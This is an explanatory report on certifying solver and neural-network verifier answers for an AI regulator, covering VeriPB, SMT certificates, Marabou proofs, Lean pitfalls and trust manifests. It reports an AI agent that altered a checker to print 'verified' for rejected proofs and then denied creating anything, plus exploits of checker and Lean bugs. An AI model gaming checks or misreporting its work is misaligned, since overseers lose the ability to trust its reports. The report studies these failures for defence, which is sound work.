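Clauses are poorly suited to counting arguments. For example, a group of pigeons can't each have their own hole if there is one hole too few. A classical theorem, which Szeider (2026) cites in *PBLean*, shows that proofs of this fact by resolution, the basic rule for combining two clauses, grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. RUP steps are only a more compact way to write resolution, so they don't avoid this growth.

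The *VeriPB* format avoids it by treating true as 1 and false as 0 and reasoning about sums. Let a, b and c be 1 if pigeons 1, 2 and 3 are in the first hole, and let ā mean 1 − a. No two pigeons may share the hole, which gives three constraints:

ā + b̄ ≥ 1, ā + c̄ ≥ 1, b̄ + c̄ ≥ 1

Adding them gives 2ā + 2b̄ + 2c̄ ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 gives ā + b̄ + c̄ ≥ 1.5, and since the left side is a whole number, it is at least 2. This means at least two of the three pigeons are outside the first hole. The same argument works for the second hole, so the two holes together have room for at most two pigeons. Adding the requirement that all three pigeons have a hole gives 0 ≥ 1.

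If the three constraints are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the VeriPB line for this derivation is `pol 1 2 + 3 + 2 d ;`. Each operation comes after the numbers it applies to, a notation that *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (2025) explains in detail. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) applies the format to solvers that look for the best solution, not just any solution, and says that VeriPB also has a more general version of the RAT rule.

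Solvers write VeriPB proofs with convenient high-level rules. An untrusted program then translates the proof into a "kernel" version that uses only eight types of rule, which a verified checker called CakePB can check. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) includes instructions for building a SAT solver that writes VeriPB proofs. Under those instructions, an "unsatisfiable" answer counts as established only if both VeriPB and CakePB accept the proof.

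CakePB gives a verdict, but Szeider's PBLean turns a VeriPB proof into a Lean theorem. Its first method builds a proof term for Lean's kernel from every step. This took 20 seconds for a proof of 233 lines and exceeded the one-minute limit on a proof of 554 lines. Because this is slow, Szeider also wrote a checker in Lean, proved once that it accepts only correct proofs, and ran it as compiled code. The checker handled a proof of about 63,000 lines in three and a half minutes. This second method also requires trusting the compiler, because Lean's kernel doesn't repeat the compiled run and a compiler bug could produce a false theorem.

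### From true and false to numbers

A claim about chlorine involves concentrations and flows, which are awkward to express using only true-or-false variables. *SMT* solvers (satisfiability modulo theories), such as z3 and cvc5, combine a SAT solver with specialized procedures for arithmetic and other theories. The SAT solver treats "x > 0" and "x < 0" as two unrelated variables and may set both to true. If it does, the arithmetic procedure adds a *theory lemma*, a clause that is always true in arithmetic, in this case ¬(x > 0) ∨ ¬(x < 0). A certificate has to justify every theory lemma it uses.

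For linear arithmetic, it can do so with a list of coefficients. Suppose the solver has to show that these three statements can't all be true:

- dose ≤ 5
- tap ≤ 0.6 × dose + 0.5
- tap > 4

Multiplying the first inequality by 0.6 and the other two by 1, then adding them, cancels the dose and the tap concentration and leaves the contradiction 4 < 3.5. The certificate needs only the coefficients 0.6, 1 and 1, and the checker does the arithmetic with exact fractions. This is called a *Farkas* step, after a theorem that guarantees such coefficients exist whenever linear inequalities over the real numbers contradict each other. Neural network verifiers also use Farkas steps.

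Some statements cover infinitely many cases, such as "at every time t, dose(t) ≤ 5". To use such a statement, the solver substitutes particular values for t. It may try thousands, but the certificate has to include only those the proof uses, and the checker confirms that each substitution is correct.

*Preprocessing* is harder to certify. Before it starts to search, an SMT solver simplifies expressions, replaces "there is a pump such that" with a name for that pump, and makes many other changes. A mistake here changes the problem, and a correct proof about the changed problem would not settle the original one. SAT solvers also preprocess their input, but their changes can usually be recorded as additions and deletions of clauses. SMT solvers make more varied changes, and their proof formats handle them in different ways.

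*Alethe*, a proof format for several solvers, lets a solver leave some detail out of its steps, and a separate program then fills in the gaps. *Alethe* (2021) acknowledges that filling in a gap can be as hard as solving an SMT problem. Carcara, the usual checker for the format, is mature, but nobody has formally verified it, as *PICID* (2025) notes. According to Philipp, it also skips some steps.

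The solver cvc5 has its own proof format, CPC, which has more than 662 rules because it follows the solver's reasoning closely. *Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a tool that translates CPC proofs into Lean so that Lean's kernel can check them. The tool supports only about 200 of the rules.

Philipp's certificates for z3 are stricter. They combine LRAT-style hints with a limited set of theory steps, including Farkas steps, substitutions and rewrites. The checker verifies a rewrite by converting both sides to a standard form and comparing them. z3 must mark any step it can't justify as a *hole*, which always fails the check. The checker certifies an answer only if every step that leads to the final contradiction passes and every assumption behind it is in the original problem. The format excludes RAT steps because a variable that stands for "tap > 4" can't be set freely. However, Philipp's checkers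 read only part of the standard input language for SMT solvers. For example, they don't certify problems with text strings.

### What large proofs cost

The Pythagorean proof was still 14 terabytes after compression, which was too large to share. Heule and colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte file describing how they had split the problem into cases. Anyone could use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 CPU hours and check it in another 16,000. But *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) reports that the link to the file no longer worked in August 2026.

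That paper introduces lrat-catcher, a tool that checks an LRAT proof while the solver is still writing it and turns the result into a Lean theorem. Nobody has to store the proof. The tool checks the steps in blocks and keeps only the clauses still in use, so it needed less than 4 GB of memory for a 491 GB proof. Szeider proved in Lean that the method is sound for every possible data stream, which means that a corrupted or malicious stream can make the check fail but can't produce a false theorem.

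The table compares the Pythagorean proof with three of Szeider's results. Each van der Waerden number in the table is the smallest *n* for which every coloring of 1 to *n* in red and blue contains either three evenly spaced red numbers or *k* evenly spaced blue ones, where *k* is 17 for the first and 18 for the second. The Keller result settled the last open case of a conjecture about tiling space with cubes.

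| Result | Size of proof | Solving (CPU hours) | Checking (CPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, 7825 | almost 200 TB | 35,000 | 16,000 |
| Van der Waerden number 279 | 2.78 TB | 224 | 111 |
| Van der Waerden number 312 | 25.9 TB | 4,045 | 1,087 |
| Keller graph | 773 GB | 51 | 199 |

All of these checks took much more computation than the one for 8051. For the first three, checking took between a quarter and a half as much computation as solving. For the Keller graph it took about four times as much, mostly because the solver had first simplified the problem using its symmetries and Lean had to check each of those changes. Using Lean accounts for part of the computation. On a 276 MB proof, lrat-catcher used about 15 times as much CPU time as lrat_isa, the fastest verified checker that Szeider tested, although lrat_isa gives only a verdict and not a theorem. Such a certificate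 helps the regulator mainly by removing the need to trust the solver, and only sometimes saves much computation.

If nobody keeps a streamed proof, an outside party, such as a regulator, who wasn't running a checker at the time has to repeat the solving. Szeider's largest experiment streamed 174 TB of proofs that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form an empty convex hexagon. Every proof passed, but an early version of the tool had recorded the results in a way that made them inconsistent when combined, so Szeider doesn't claim the theorem. Because the proofs weren't kept, a repair would mean solving everything again.

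The theorems that Szeider claims rely on compiled code, as in PBLean, and Lean records each compiled run as an extra axiom. The theorem about the number 312 depends on 914,425 such axioms. That number is less alarming than it sounds because the axioms all depend on the same compiler and runtime, but a regulator who uses Comparator would have to decide to allow them.

### Checkers written by AI agents, and the bugs they exposed

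Philipp's project started from Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Verus turns a program and its specification into many SMT problems and accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them. An AI system rewarded for programs that Verus accepts could therefore be rewarded for an incorrect program because of a bug in z3.

AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs in the project, and a human reviewed only the specifications. For most proof formats, the agents wrote a reference checker in Isabelle, with a proof that it is sound, and a faster one in Rust, which they verified with Verus. The fast LRAT checker is about as fast as the fastest unverified one. Since Verus relies on z3, Philipp used the checkers to certify z3's answers about the checkers' own code. That would be circular if the fast checkers were the only ones, but the Isabelle versions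 don't depend on Verus.

The checkers certified all 3,726 SMT problems that Verus generated for 20 Rust packages. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and a separate verified chain handled the other 16, which involved fixed-width binary numbers. Checking took 1,345 seconds on a laptop, slightly less than the 1,405 seconds Verus needed for its own work. The packages were the three checkers and 17 of the project's own examples, which makes the result less impressive. Philipp says it shows only that the format covers the code it was built for.

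The project also covers answer-set programming, in which a solver looks for solutions to a set of logical rules. A claim that no solution exists, or that a given solution is the best, is as hard to check as a claim of unsatisfiability. The solver clingo tried to produce a proof in 15,693 runs. Both checkers accepted the proof in 15,662 of them, and the other 31 produced no valid proof.

In one test, Verus accepted the code of an LRAT checker deliberately altered to print "verified" for every proof it rejected, because the theorem covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed. Philipp has since extended the verification to the choice of message, and each checker comes with a list of what people still have to trust.

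The agents compared their results with those of other tools and found soundness bugs in three existing checkers. One of them, drat-trim, reads a number that starts with a zero as octal, so it takes −010 to mean −8. Given a formula that requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, with the 10 written as 010, it finds a contradiction that isn't there and accepts a one-line proof. Another checker, lrat-check, accepts the empty clause with no hints, and lrat-trim accepts some proofs that use a clause such as "x or not x" as if it forced a value. A developer who wanted to deceive a regulator could write files that exploit these bugs, though solvers don't normally produce such files.

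The agents also found bugs in five solvers. For example, z3 returned "unsatisfiable" when asked for a subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and for which B ∪ B has four members, although {0, 1, 2, 3} is such a set. clasp, which is part of clingo, missed solutions and sometimes reported a solution as optimal when a better one existed. Boolector and an older version of Bitwuzla misread some temporary names. On 18 November 2026, Philipp reported the bugs that were still open in maintained tools. Within three days, clasp's developers had fixed theirs and z3's developers had fixed two out of three, but nobody had answered the drat-trim report.

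The bug in the fifth solver, Sundance, is the most instructive for an outside party. An SMT problem can add an assumption temporarily and withdraw it later, but Sundance ignored the withdrawals. Given a problem that assumed x = 1, withdrew that assumption and then assumed x = 2, it answered "unsatisfiable" and supplied a proof. Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, because x can't be both 1 and 2, but the original problem never required both at once. To catch this, a checker has to read the original problem, as Philipp's SMT checkers do, rather than rely on the solver's version of it. A developer who wants to keep the proof secret can use a zero-knowledge protocol like the one Karthikeyan and colleagues improved, but the regulator would still need to know exactly which formula the proof is about.

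Somebody also has to translate the problem into that formula. Bright, Keita and Stevens (2025), in *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations*, used a SAT solver to confirm an earlier search for certain number grids. They argue that this requires less trust than a custom search program, because people have to trust only the translation into clauses and a simple proof checker. The alternative is to write two search programs independently, but this has failed before because both programs missed the same objects. The translation for the Pythagorean problem was 19 lines of C, which a careful reader can check by hand. A translation of the water plant, with its pipes, pumps and chemistry, would be much longer, and an error in it could make the formula unsatisfiable even though a harmful combination of settings exists.

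## How neural network verifiers write proofs

The AI system at the water plant might contain a neural network that computes the chlorine dose from the flow, temperature and demand. The regulator could ask whether any readings in the plant's normal range would make the network output a dose above 5. A *neural network verifier* is a program that checks whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden output.

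This question is easier to turn into a formula than one about the whole plant. A trained network already consists of equations, so a program can translate it without anyone having to describe pipes or chemistry. But the answer covers only the dose the network chooses, not the chlorine that reaches the tap.

A verifier's "yes" is easy to check by running the network on the input it found, but a "no" needs a proof, as with a SAT solver. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added such proofs to an existing verifier, Marabou. At the time, they knew of no other verifier that could produce them.

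### Splitting a network into linear cases

Their method covers networks built from *ReLU* (rectified linear) units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum *b* of its inputs. If *b* is positive, the unit is *active* and outputs *b*. Otherwise, it is *inactive* and outputs 0.

Fixing the phase of every unit leaves only linear equations and bounds. These form a *linear program*, which standard algorithms can solve quickly. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of phases, so a verifier has to rule out most of them in large groups.

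Isac and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output *y*:

- b1 = x1 − x2, and f1 = ReLU(b1)
- b2 = −2·f1, and f2 = ReLU(b2)
- y = f2

The input x1 is between 2 and 3, and x2 is between −1 and 1. Outputs from 0.25 to 0.5 are forbidden. A person can see that b1 is at least 1, so f1 is also at least 1. It follows that b2 is at most −2, so the output is always 0.

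Marabou starts by ignoring the ReLU rule and solving the linear program that remains. If this has no solution, a forbidden output is impossible. If it has a solution that also obeys the ReLU rule, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise Marabou picks a unit, splits the problem into an active and an inactive case, and repeats the process on each. The proof is a tree that records these splits, with a contradiction at the end of every branch. The tree for the toy network has three such endpoints, or leaves:

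| Leaf | What the case adds | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 inactive | b1 ≤ 0, f1 = 0 | The inputs force b1 ≥ 1 |
| Unit 1 active, unit 2 inactive | f1 = b1, b1 ≥ 0, b2 ≤ 0, f2 = 0 | A forbidden output needs f2 ≥ 0.25 |
| Both units active | f1 = b1, b1 ≥ 0, f2 = b2, b2 ≥ 0 | The equations force b2 ≤ −2 |

### The certificate at each leaf

The checker has to confirm the last contradiction without solving a linear program itself. For this, the leaf contains a list of multipliers, (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0), one for each of the five equations in that case. The three equations with nonzero multipliers are:

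- x1 − x2 − b1 = 0, multiplied by −2
- −2·f1 − b2 = 0, multiplied by 1
- b1 − f1 = 0, multiplied by −2

When the checker adds these equations, b1 and f1 cancel and leave −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 = 0. x1 is at least 2, x2 is at most 1, and b2 is at least 0 because the second unit is active. The left side is therefore at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it can't equal 0 and this case is impossible.

This is a Farkas step, like those in SMT proofs. For a leaf, the theorem behind it, *Farkas' lemma*, takes the following form. Suppose the variables x₁, …, xₙ have to satisfy the linear equations A·x = 0, and each xᵢ has to lie between a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ. No values meet all these conditions exactly when there is a list of multipliers *w* for which the combined equation c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ = 0, with coefficients c = wᵀA, satisfies

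(sum of cᵢuᵢ over positive cᵢ) + (sum of cᵢlᵢ over negative cᵢ) < 0

The left-hand side is the largest value the combined row can take within the bounds. If it is negative, the row can never equal 0.

To check a whole proof, the checker first confirms that the root of the tree matches the original question. It then confirms that each split covers both phases of a ReLU that exists in the network, and that the multipliers at each leaf lead to a contradiction. These checks take only addition, multiplication and comparison.

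Real proofs also contain lemmas. Splitting takes a lot of computation, so verifiers first try to narrow the bounds on each variable. In the toy network, the inputs force b1 ≥ 1, so a verifier that used this fact would never need to consider the case where the first unit is inactive. When a bound follows from the equations, Marabou can justify it with another list of multipliers. Other bounds depend on the ReLU rule. For example, if a unit's output is at most 5, its weighted sum is also at most 5. The proof records these ReLU-based bounds as lemmas, and the checker accepts a lemma only if it follows one of a fixed list of rules.

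### Proofs about aircraft collision avoidance

Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They checked four properties of each network, for 180 checks in total, and Marabou reported that no forbidden output existed in 113 of them.

The proofs for those 113 cases had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, an average of about 13,000 per proof. Writing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to Marabou's running time. Checking was 66.5% faster than solving, according to the paper, which probably means it took about a third of the time.

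The 5.7% may leave out some of the overhead, because the researchers switched off some of Marabou's methods for narrowing bounds during the experiments, as the proofs didn't yet support them. Marabou also simplifies the question before recording the proof, so the proof doesn't cover that step. Uncertified preprocessing in an SMT solver leaves the same gap.

The checker rejected 77 leaves, spread over 16 of the 113 proofs, probably because Marabou calculates with rounded numbers and the rounding had made the multipliers inaccurate. The SMT solver cvc5 then showed that all 77 cases were impossible, in under 20 seconds each, so Marabou's answers were correct despite the faulty proofs. A strict regulator would still have rejected about one proof in seven until the developer repaired it, which is inconvenient but much better than accepting a false one.

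### Checking with exact arithmetic

The checker in that experiment was a C++ program that also used rounded numbers, so in principle it could accept a bad leaf. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement, Imarabou, that uses exact arithmetic. It is written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them in the same language.

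Proofs in Imandra show that multipliers which pass the check rule out a leaf, that the two phases of a ReLU unit cover every possibility, and that all eight of Marabou's lemma rules are valid. The theorem that would join these results was left for future work. It would state that whenever the checker accepts a complete tree, no forbidden output exists.

The exact checker, Imarabou, is very slow. On 90 questions about a network that steers a small robot, Marabou took about 0.92 seconds to find an answer and the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds to check the proof. Imarabou took about 106 seconds on average. Desmartin and colleagues think much of the difference comes from data structures they chose to make the proofs easier, so a faster version may be possible.

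Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes letting the solver calculate with rounded numbers but requiring it to export its multipliers as exact fractions, which a checker then verifies exactly. The paper's version of Farkas' lemma writes all the constraints as inequalities and requires every variable to cancel completely, so multipliers that are slightly off would fail.

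Marabou's version tolerates more rounding error. If rounding changed the first multiplier in the toy proof from −2 to −1.99, a small multiple of b1 would remain in the combined row, but the row's largest possible value would be −1.99, so the proof would still be valid. Gokavarapu also proves that an impossible case with *d* variables always has a certificate with at most *d* + 1 nonzero multipliers, which limits how large each leaf needs to be. A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), describes how a solver could combine such certificates into one tree, but only outlines the experiments that would test this approach.

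### Making the proofs smaller

Memory is a more immediate problem than checking speed. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) ran the proof-producing Marabou on the 180 ACAS Xu questions with 16 GB of memory. Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of them. It stored every lemma it learned, including many that the final proof did not use.

Whenever Marabou closes a leaf, the new method works backwards to find the lemmas that the leaf depends on, then the lemmas that those depend on. It deletes the rest once no later case could need them. It also checks whether the proof would still hold without some of the lemmas it uses. In one example, the combined row can reach at most −2 with a lemma and at most −1 without it. Since both bounds are negative, the proof doesn't need the lemma.

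The table gives averages before and after minimization for three sets of networks. CORA is a set of image classifiers, and SafeNLP is a set of small networks that classify sentences.

| Networks | Lists of multipliers per proof | Checking time (seconds) | Solving time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 → 7.8 | 266 → 295 |
| CORA | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 | 1,278 → 1,583 |
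| SafeNLP | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 | 14.7 → 14.9 |

For the CORA networks, checking originally took longer than solving. After minimization, it took about a sixth of the time. Smaller proofs might also make exact checking more practical. If Imarabou were as much slower on ACAS Xu as it was on the robot, an average proof would take about 39 hours to check before minimization and less than five hours after.

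Another way to get a smaller proof is to shrink the network first. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) merge units that have similar bounds and add a margin to cover the error this introduces. The smaller network outputs a range instead of a single number. The certificate contains one proof that this range never includes a forbidden output and another that it always contains the original network's output. Many verifiers already use such simplifications to handle larger networks, but existing proof formats didn't support them. Elboher and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and haven't yet measured how much it saves.

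### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Exact checking shows whether rounding led the verifier to a false conclusion, but the network also rounds. The proof is about a network that calculates with real numbers, while the network at the plant uses *floating-point* numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. In double precision, the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 is either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two the computer adds first. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

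Rounding doesn't matter for the toy network, because its output is 0 and the nearest forbidden value is 0.25. It could matter if a dosing network's largest possible output is 4.9999999 and the limit is 5. The proof would be correct, but the real machine might exceed the limit, and an attacker could search for inputs that make it do so. A developer could address this by proving a stricter limit, such as 4.99, and separately showing that rounding never changes the output by more than 0.01.

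The organizers of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition face the same gap when they judge counterexamples. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier rules let a counterexample miss the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it.

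Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must be exactly within the region. The organizers run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output is exactly within the forbidden set, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed the property holds loses points. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the other tools lose no points. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because different software could still produce a different result for an input extremely close to the boundary.

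### A competition without certificates

VNN-COMP is a good guide to what verifiers can do, but it doesn't require a certificate when a tool reports that a property holds. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that a property holds as a longer-term goal. Until tools have to provide such proofs, a false claim of this kind will usually go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

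SobolBox, one of the 2026 entries, samples many inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation within the range it has seen. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound, since the true range could be wider. The organizers still counted 204 "holds" answers from SobolBox, and only two incorrect results of any kind. Most of those 204 properties may well be true, but a regulator couldn't tell from the scoring which ones are.

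The second-place tool, Vibecheck, is a more serious test of whether certificates are necessary. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. In the main track it reported that a property held in 1,947 cases, compared with 1,982 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, and the organizers recorded no incorrect results for it. That record is better than those of several older tools, but it is evidence about Vibecheck's answers in general, whereas a certificate would let the regulator check its answer about the plant.

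The competition's networks range from a few hundred parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million, in an image classifier. Proof-producing verifiers work on much smaller networks than that classifier. The 2025 minimization study included every competition benchmark that the proof-producing Marabou could reasonably handle, and the largest network in those benchmarks had about 575,000 parameters.

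### What a proof can say about a learned estimator

The network could also be a learned estimator, like the one that produced the regulator's figure of 0.0087. A verifier might prove that the network's estimated probability of harm stays below 0.01 for every flow and temperature within 10% of the current readings. The last step in such a network usually converts log-odds into a probability with a smooth curve, which the ReLU method doesn't cover. But the probability always rises with the log-odds, so the verifier only needs to prove that the log-odds stay below ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6.

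Verifiers can also check whether a network's prediction moves in the right direction when its inputs change. VNN-COMP includes this check for a network that predicts how long an aircraft component will last. A regulator worried about overdosing could ask for a similar proof that the estimated harm never falls as the chlorine dose rises.

These proofs would be much harder to get for something like LawZero's Predictor, which has to read questions in ordinary language. Language models use *transformers*, a type of network with more complicated operations than ReLU. The competition's benchmark for image-reading transformers uses two models with at most 76,000 parameters, and its proposers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify.

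It is also unclear which region of inputs to choose when the input is a sentence. The SafeNLP benchmark uses a separate language model to turn a sentence and many rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers, then draws the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier has to show that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording could easily fall outside the box.

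Even with a convenient region and a small network, a proof that the estimate stays below 0.01 doesn't show that the estimate is right. A network that outputs 0.001 for every input would pass, and so might one trained on another plant's tap samples. To prove that the output is close to the true posterior probability, someone would have to write that posterior into the specification. For the two theories about the flow meter, the posterior is a short formula, although it involves a division that Marabou's linear equations can't express directly. For all the theories that can be written as computer programs, the posterior requires a sum that is impossible to compute, which is why the developer trained a network.

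## What a checked proof leaves on trust

Suppose the developer of the water plant's AI system submits a proof about chlorine, and every kernel the regulator runs accepts it. Unless the kernels share a bug, the theorem follows from the axioms of Lean's logic. The regulator still doesn't know whether the theorem expresses the claim it cares about, or whether the real plant behaves like the theorem's equations.

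### True theorems that miss the point

Lean requires every arithmetic operation to return a value, which leads to some surprising conventions. For example, 2 divided by 0 is 0. For natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), 2 − 3 is also 0. A regulator who wants to keep the chlorine at the tap within a limit of 4, measured in whole units, might ask for a proof that the margin below the limit is never negative:

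`theorem margin (tap : ℕ) : 0 ≤ 4 - tap`

This is easy to prove but worthless, because it holds even when the tap reading is 100, since 4 − 100 evaluates to 0. Division can be just as misleading. If the specification calculates the concentration as chlorine divided by flow, the calculated concentration is 0 when the flow stops, although dosing into standing water could be very dangerous.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched for such mistakes in five sets of Lean problems used to test AI provers. Their automated checkers produced 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of these sets, which contain 10,318 problems in total. In 398 cases the checkers also produced machine-checkable evidence of a serious fault, such as a false statement or contradictory assumptions. Neither number is an error rate, because the same problem often appears in several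 versions. More than half of the 398 cases are in one set, ProverBench, where the checkers flagged 199 uses of axioms.

A problem can also be misstated in ways that don't involve arithmetic. Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, solved a formal version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask. Nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. In another case, a problem's assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them.

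A contradiction could easily get into a long description of a water plant. If one equation implied a flow of at least 10 and another a flow of at most 8, the developer could prove that the water was safe at any dose. The regulator can guard against this by asking for a plant state that satisfies all the equations.

Mistakes can also make a statement impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 faulty problems that neither of two AI provers had solved, and afterwards one prover solved three of them and the other solved two. A regulator would probably notice this kind of mistake, because no proof would arrive. A claim that is too weak is more dangerous, because the regulator would receive a proof that passes the check.

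AI systems can help review statements, but somebody still has to read them. On a test set of 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Newer models may well do better.

Comparator can't improve a bad theorem. It also lets the regulator leave a definition blank for the developer to fill in, and then checks little more than the definition's name and type. Lean's documentation warns that solvers can abuse this. For example, a solver asked whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false could fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" as the answer and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. A regulator who lacked the expertise to describe the plant and left its equations to the developer would face the same problem on a larger scale.

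### Extra axioms and compiled code

An *axiom* is a statement that Lean's kernel accepts without proof. Anyone can add one to a Lean file, including one that asserts that the chlorine is safe. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a theorem depends on. Three axioms are a standard part of Lean's logic, and a regulator should ask about any others on the list.

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 13 million lines of Lean. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, presents a false proof that fits in a screenshot. The false proof uses `native_decide`, a tactic that records the result of a compiled calculation as an axiom, as in Szeider's SAT proofs.

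The false proof relies on extracting one byte from a text, starting at an extremely large position. Lean's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that the same string was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction prove Fermat's theorem.

The kernel worked correctly, and Lean displayed its usual blue ticks. Checking the proof with additional kernels wouldn't have helped, because they don't rerun the compiled code. But `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom with `native_decide` in its name. The Lean developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

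The regulator can tell Comparator to reject every axiom except the standard three. This would have stopped the false proof, but it would also exclude Szeider's largest results.

Lean can also report success when the kernel has not checked a theorem at all. A bug in the `apply?` tactic allowed this before Lean 4.20.0, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it affected at least three proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Rute (2025) warned on a Lean discussion forum that the list of axioms comes from user-interface code, which may have bugs too. A list with no suspicious axioms also doesn't rule out a kernel bug. According to Openwall (2026), a security site, an exploit of the kind behind the false Collatz disproof produced an empty axiom list.

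Lean's manual lists two more checks between the blue ticks and Comparator:

| Check | What it adds | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks | The kernel has accepted this theorem | Unfinished proofs in the files it builds on |
| `#print axioms` | Reveals unfinished proofs, extra axioms and compiled runs | Code that adds theorems without the kernel |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Corrupted files and code that changes what the statement means |
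| Comparator | Compares the statements, limits the axioms and isolates the developer's code | A wrong statement, a bug shared by every kernel, or an escape from the sandbox |

Comparator can now also use two kernels that the manual describes as verified, con-leche and con-ron. They make a shared kernel bug less likely.

### Code around the theorem

If the plant runs a program that comes with a proof, the proof may cover only part of the program. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a file compression library, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original. That theorem on its own would also hold for a program that merely copied the data.

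The kirancodes.me post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author asked a Claude agent to attack the library in April 2026. The author first removed the proofs and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified. More than 105 million automated tests found no memory errors in the verified code but exposed two bugs elsewhere.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime system, which every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n*. A tiny ZIP file with a listed content size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes makes this sum overflow, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and the program then tries to read far more into them. The other bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, and no theorems covered that code. It didn't compare the listed size with the file's actual size, so a false listing could make the program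 run out of memory and crash. A verified dosing program could fail in similar ways if the code that reads its sensor messages had no proof.

Parsers deserve particular suspicion because they determine which statement the checker verifies. In a review of Philipp's project, 18 errors were planted in one trusted parser, and the original tests missed 15 of them, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The project now has 101 more tests, which catch all 18 errors.

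Hardware is also part of the trusted base. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the machines they ran on.

### Trust manifests

An outside party needs a list of everything a checked proof leaves on trust. Philipp's project attaches a *trust manifest* to everything it produces. The manifest records each component that nobody has proved correct and why it is there. These components include parsers, the code that prints verdicts, and every place where a proof uses a command such as `sorry` or `assume` to skip a step. A separate tool compares the skipped steps in the code with the manifest and fails if they differ.

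The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and verified Rust, but a person has to review only about 5,100 lines of specifications. The manifest also covers roughly 8,500 lines of parsers, drivers and output code, which no human has reviewed.

It also lists the part of Verus that translates Rust programs for the solver. Philipp knows of three bugs in that part, and each lets Verus accept a false guarantee about an ordinary program.

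Manifests can be wrong too. When Philipp planted defects to test the system, the comparison tool missed an instruction to assume a false statement, because the instruction was in a type of file the tool didn't scan. In a separate test, an AI agent changed a checker so that the checker could print "verified" for a rejected proof, and the agent then reported that it had created nothing. Philipp has fixed these gaps, but the protections still run under the agents' user account, and no outside party signs the manifests. A regulator should therefore run the comparison on its own computer.

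### Inside the world model

For the water plant, the largest entry in a manifest would be the world model. Suppose the developer proves that, within this model, the probability of harm is below 1 in 1,000. If the regulator thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is badly wrong, and has no idea what would happen in that case, it can conclude only that the probability of harm is below 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02, or about 21 in 1,000. Even a proof that harm is impossible within the model would only reduce this to 20 in 1,000.

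The strength of the verifier is a separate matter. This is the full scale from Dalrymple and colleagues:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Runs ad hoc tests (1), a standard set of tests (2), or tests with randomized details (3) |
| 4–5 | Searches for failures by adapting its inputs to the system's responses (4), and also to its internal states (5) |
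| 6–7 | Would eventually cover every input (6), and starts where failures seem most likely (7) |
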